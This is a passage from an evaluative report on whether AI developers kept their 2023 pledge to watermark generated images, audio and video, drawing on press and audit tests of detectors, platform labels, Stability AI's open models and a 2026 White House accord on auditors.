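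The sample also included six companies that had not signed the pledge but ran their own image models on their own websites. Four of them (Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway and xAI) marked their images. Six companies are too few to compare usefully with the signatories, but the four that marked their images show that developers can adopt marking without signing the pledge.

A product can also mark a file and then give the user a copy without the mark. In January 2026, a journalist at the technology news site The Decoder checked a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. On OpenAI's own website, the download button kept the Content Credentials metadata, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without it, so no other platform had removed it. This was one quick test, and Sora videos also carried a visible watermark.

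Audio has received far less attention, although much of OpenAI's public audio may have had no watermark until 19 months after the 2025 study's cut-off. By then, OpenAI had already received that study's point about audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports, in an update dated 31 July, that supported audio from ChatGPT and the API "now includes" SynthID. The only earlier audio watermark it mentions is the one in Voice Engine. Some of the unwatermarked audio may have fallen outside the pledge anyway, because of the exception for assistants' default voices.

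### Does the mark survive a crop?

In July 2026 Reuters tested the detector that Meta had just released alongside its new image generator, Muse Image. As GDN Online reported, the detector recognised all 40 original images. When Reuters cropped the same images to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 22 of them (55%).

Because the originals passed, the test is good evidence that cropping caused the failures. Meta answered that the tool was a preview and that its watermark was designed to survive common edits but might be lost in a heavy crop. Cutting away two-thirds of a picture is a fairly heavy crop, but cutting away half is routine on social media. A watermark that often fails in this range is hard to call "robust" in the everyday sense, although the pledge sets no threshold.

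In August, Indicator, a publication about online deception, worked with the human rights group WITNESS on a wider test. They looked for detectors from 13 companies, including five signatories: Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The testers ran 243 checks, and only one of the six detectors they found recognised every image from its own company's generator.

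The August results reflect the companies' practices ten days after the detector rules in California and the EU took effect. They are therefore a poor measure of what the voluntary pledge achieved alone, and they probably overstate its effect, since some companies released detectors only as those laws approached. A company without a public detector has not necessarily broken the pledge.

### When a label is missing

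Several of the best-known tests measured whether social networks label AI content. The networks did poorly, but a missing label does not show that an AI developer broke the pledge. Developers promised to mark their output, but the pledge did not require platforms to preserve those marks or display labels. A platform that removes a mark or hides it from users therefore does not break the pledge, even if its owner also runs AI generators, as Google and Meta do.

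The Washington Post's 2025 test mainly found failures by social platforms rather than by the AI developer. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, the newspaper uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms. The developer had put a digital marker in the file, but all eight platforms removed it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that users had to open.

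Indicator's two audits of platforms are harder to interpret because they measured the whole process, from generating content to labelling it. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

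For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Results also varied with the device used for the upload, even for the same generator and platform.

Comparing platforms helps to show whether a missing label is the fault of the AI company or the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of the OpenAI content correctly, according to the IPTC, the press industry body behind a widely used standard for photo metadata. OpenAI's files therefore probably carried readable marks, and other platforms that missed OpenAI content were most likely at fault.

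Indicator found that images and videos from Meta's website, meta.ai, did not seem to carry Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The IPTC pointed out that Meta instead marks its files with the IPTC's own "Digital Source Type" metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Meta did mark the files, and the pledge doesn't require C2PA. But the metadata field Meta used only records how a file was made, for example by a generative model, and the pledge promised a mark that identifies the service or model. Meta would need its hidden watermark, or another metadata field, to meet that part. Its choice also made labelling harder for other platforms, which fits poorly with the promise to work towards a common framework.

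### Who can use Google's and OpenAI's detectors?

The public can now use both, which is the clearest improvement since the end of 2024.

At first, few people outside Google could use its SynthID detector. By early 2025, developers could check images from Google's Imagen models through its cloud service, and Rijsbosch and colleagues built that check into their own tool. Later that year, Google opened a detector web page to journalists and other early testers. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), which compares companies' documents rather than testing their products, still listed access to the image detector as limited.

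Google then added the check to its Gemini chatbot, the Chrome browser and Google Search between late 2025 and 2026 (European Broadcasting Union [EBU], 2026). Anyone can now upload an image or video to Gemini and ask whether AI made it.

The evidence on how well this works is thin. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, removed the visible watermarks from five images made by Google's Nano Banana Pro model and gave them to Gemini, which recognised all five. But the EBU saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image. The fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini could confuse the results for different items in the same chat, so a chatbot can evidently give the wrong answer even when the watermark works. Google told them on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and their testing appeared to confirm this.

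At the end of 2024, OpenAI's image classifier was still closed to the public, and ChatGPT was no substitute for it. When NewsGuard asked ChatGPT about videos made with Sora, it failed to identify 92% of them as fake, The Decoder reported. OpenAI did not claim at the time that ChatGPT could recognise its own content, so this was not a test of an official detector.

In May 2026 OpenAI added SynthID to its images and opened a public verification page. In July it added an API and support for audio files. The page now accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and checks them for C2PA metadata and SynthID.

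The tool still cannot check video, according to the EBU, even though OpenAI has offered a video generator. It also cannot recognise older, unwatermarked images that have lost their metadata. When the tool finds no signal, OpenAI does not conclude that the file came from elsewhere, and an outside tester cannot tell whether OpenAI failed to mark the file or someone removed the mark later.

### Apple is still untested

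Apple lost its points in the 2025 study because it had only announced that it intended to label AI images. None of the output tests above shows whether it has since done so, and Indicator's August census of 13 companies did not include Apple.

Someone with a recent iPhone could generate a picture in Apple's Image Playground app, export it and check the metadata for provenance information within minutes. Finding it would resolve the study's main doubt about Apple's images. Finding none would be harder to interpret, because the app launched in December 2024 with cartoon-like styles, and the pledge excludes content that people can readily distinguish from reality. The tester would therefore have to use the most realistic style available, and should also try Apple's photo-editing tools.

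### Stability AI's downloadable models

Users can run at least some of Stability AI's downloadable models without the marking its API adds. Rijsbosch and colleagues tried two of these models on Hugging Face and detected no mark in the images, but they did detect one in images from DreamStudio, the company's own website.

Other companies' products were inconsistent too. Six of the apps and websites that the study classed as API-based named a version of Stable Diffusion as a model they used. Two of them marked some of their images, and the other four marked none. The researchers explain that most current marking happens after the model has generated an image. Anyone running a downloaded model can therefore leave that step out, deliberately or because they never knew about it.

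Whether this breaks the pledge depends on the model and on what counts as Stability AI's "system". Both unmarked models came out before the company signed in September 2023, so the pledge probably doesn't cover them. Stability AI could also argue that its system is the API or DreamStudio, and that Hugging Face or an app developer is responsible for the rest. That argument is weaker for models it has released since signing, because it chose to publish them knowing that users could run them without its API.

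A developer can make removal harder by training the watermark into the model, so that every picture comes out marked without a separate step. Meta's Stable Signature works this way. A skilled user could still try to remove the watermark by retraining the model, but ordinary users would get marked images by default. A useful follow-up would be to download Stable Diffusion 3.5, Stability AI's flagship in the 2025 study, run it with the standard settings and check the images for a watermark.

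### What only an inside auditor could measure

Outsiders can show that a particular file has no mark, but they cannot work out what share of a company's output is marked, because they do not know how many images come from each product, subscription plan, API customer or older model. An auditor with access to the company's records could count the images from each source.

Outsiders also have difficulty estimating error rates. Meta's detector recognised all 40 of Reuters' original images, but even if those images were a random sample, the detector could still miss about 7% of originals. At that rate, a tester would see no misses in 40 tries about one time in 20. By the same calculation, NewsGuard's five successes with Gemini are compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%. Larger samples would narrow these ranges, but outsiders would still have to guess which edits people usually make and how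 often.

An inside auditor could run the company's detector on many thousands of known AI images and genuine photographs, then report both misses and false alarms. At Google or Meta, the auditor could also follow watermarked files from the company's generator to its own social platform to see how many arrive with the watermark intact. The auditor could also test watermarks whose detectors the company keeps private.

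### The September 2026 accord brings in auditors, but not for this

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for an external auditor at each company. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had also signed the 2023 commitments, but the sixth company, SpaceX, had not. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the White House published a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors. The accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

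The auditors' remit under the AI accord does not include content marking. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the auditor must assess whether a company's internal controls work. These controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's most advanced models, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent the models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the auditor's task in much the same way and does not mention watermarks, provenance or detectors either.

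A company could still ask its auditor to examine marking, or include it in the minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027, but the accord requires neither. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Stability AI all offer image generators and signed the 2023 pledge, but they have not signed the accord.
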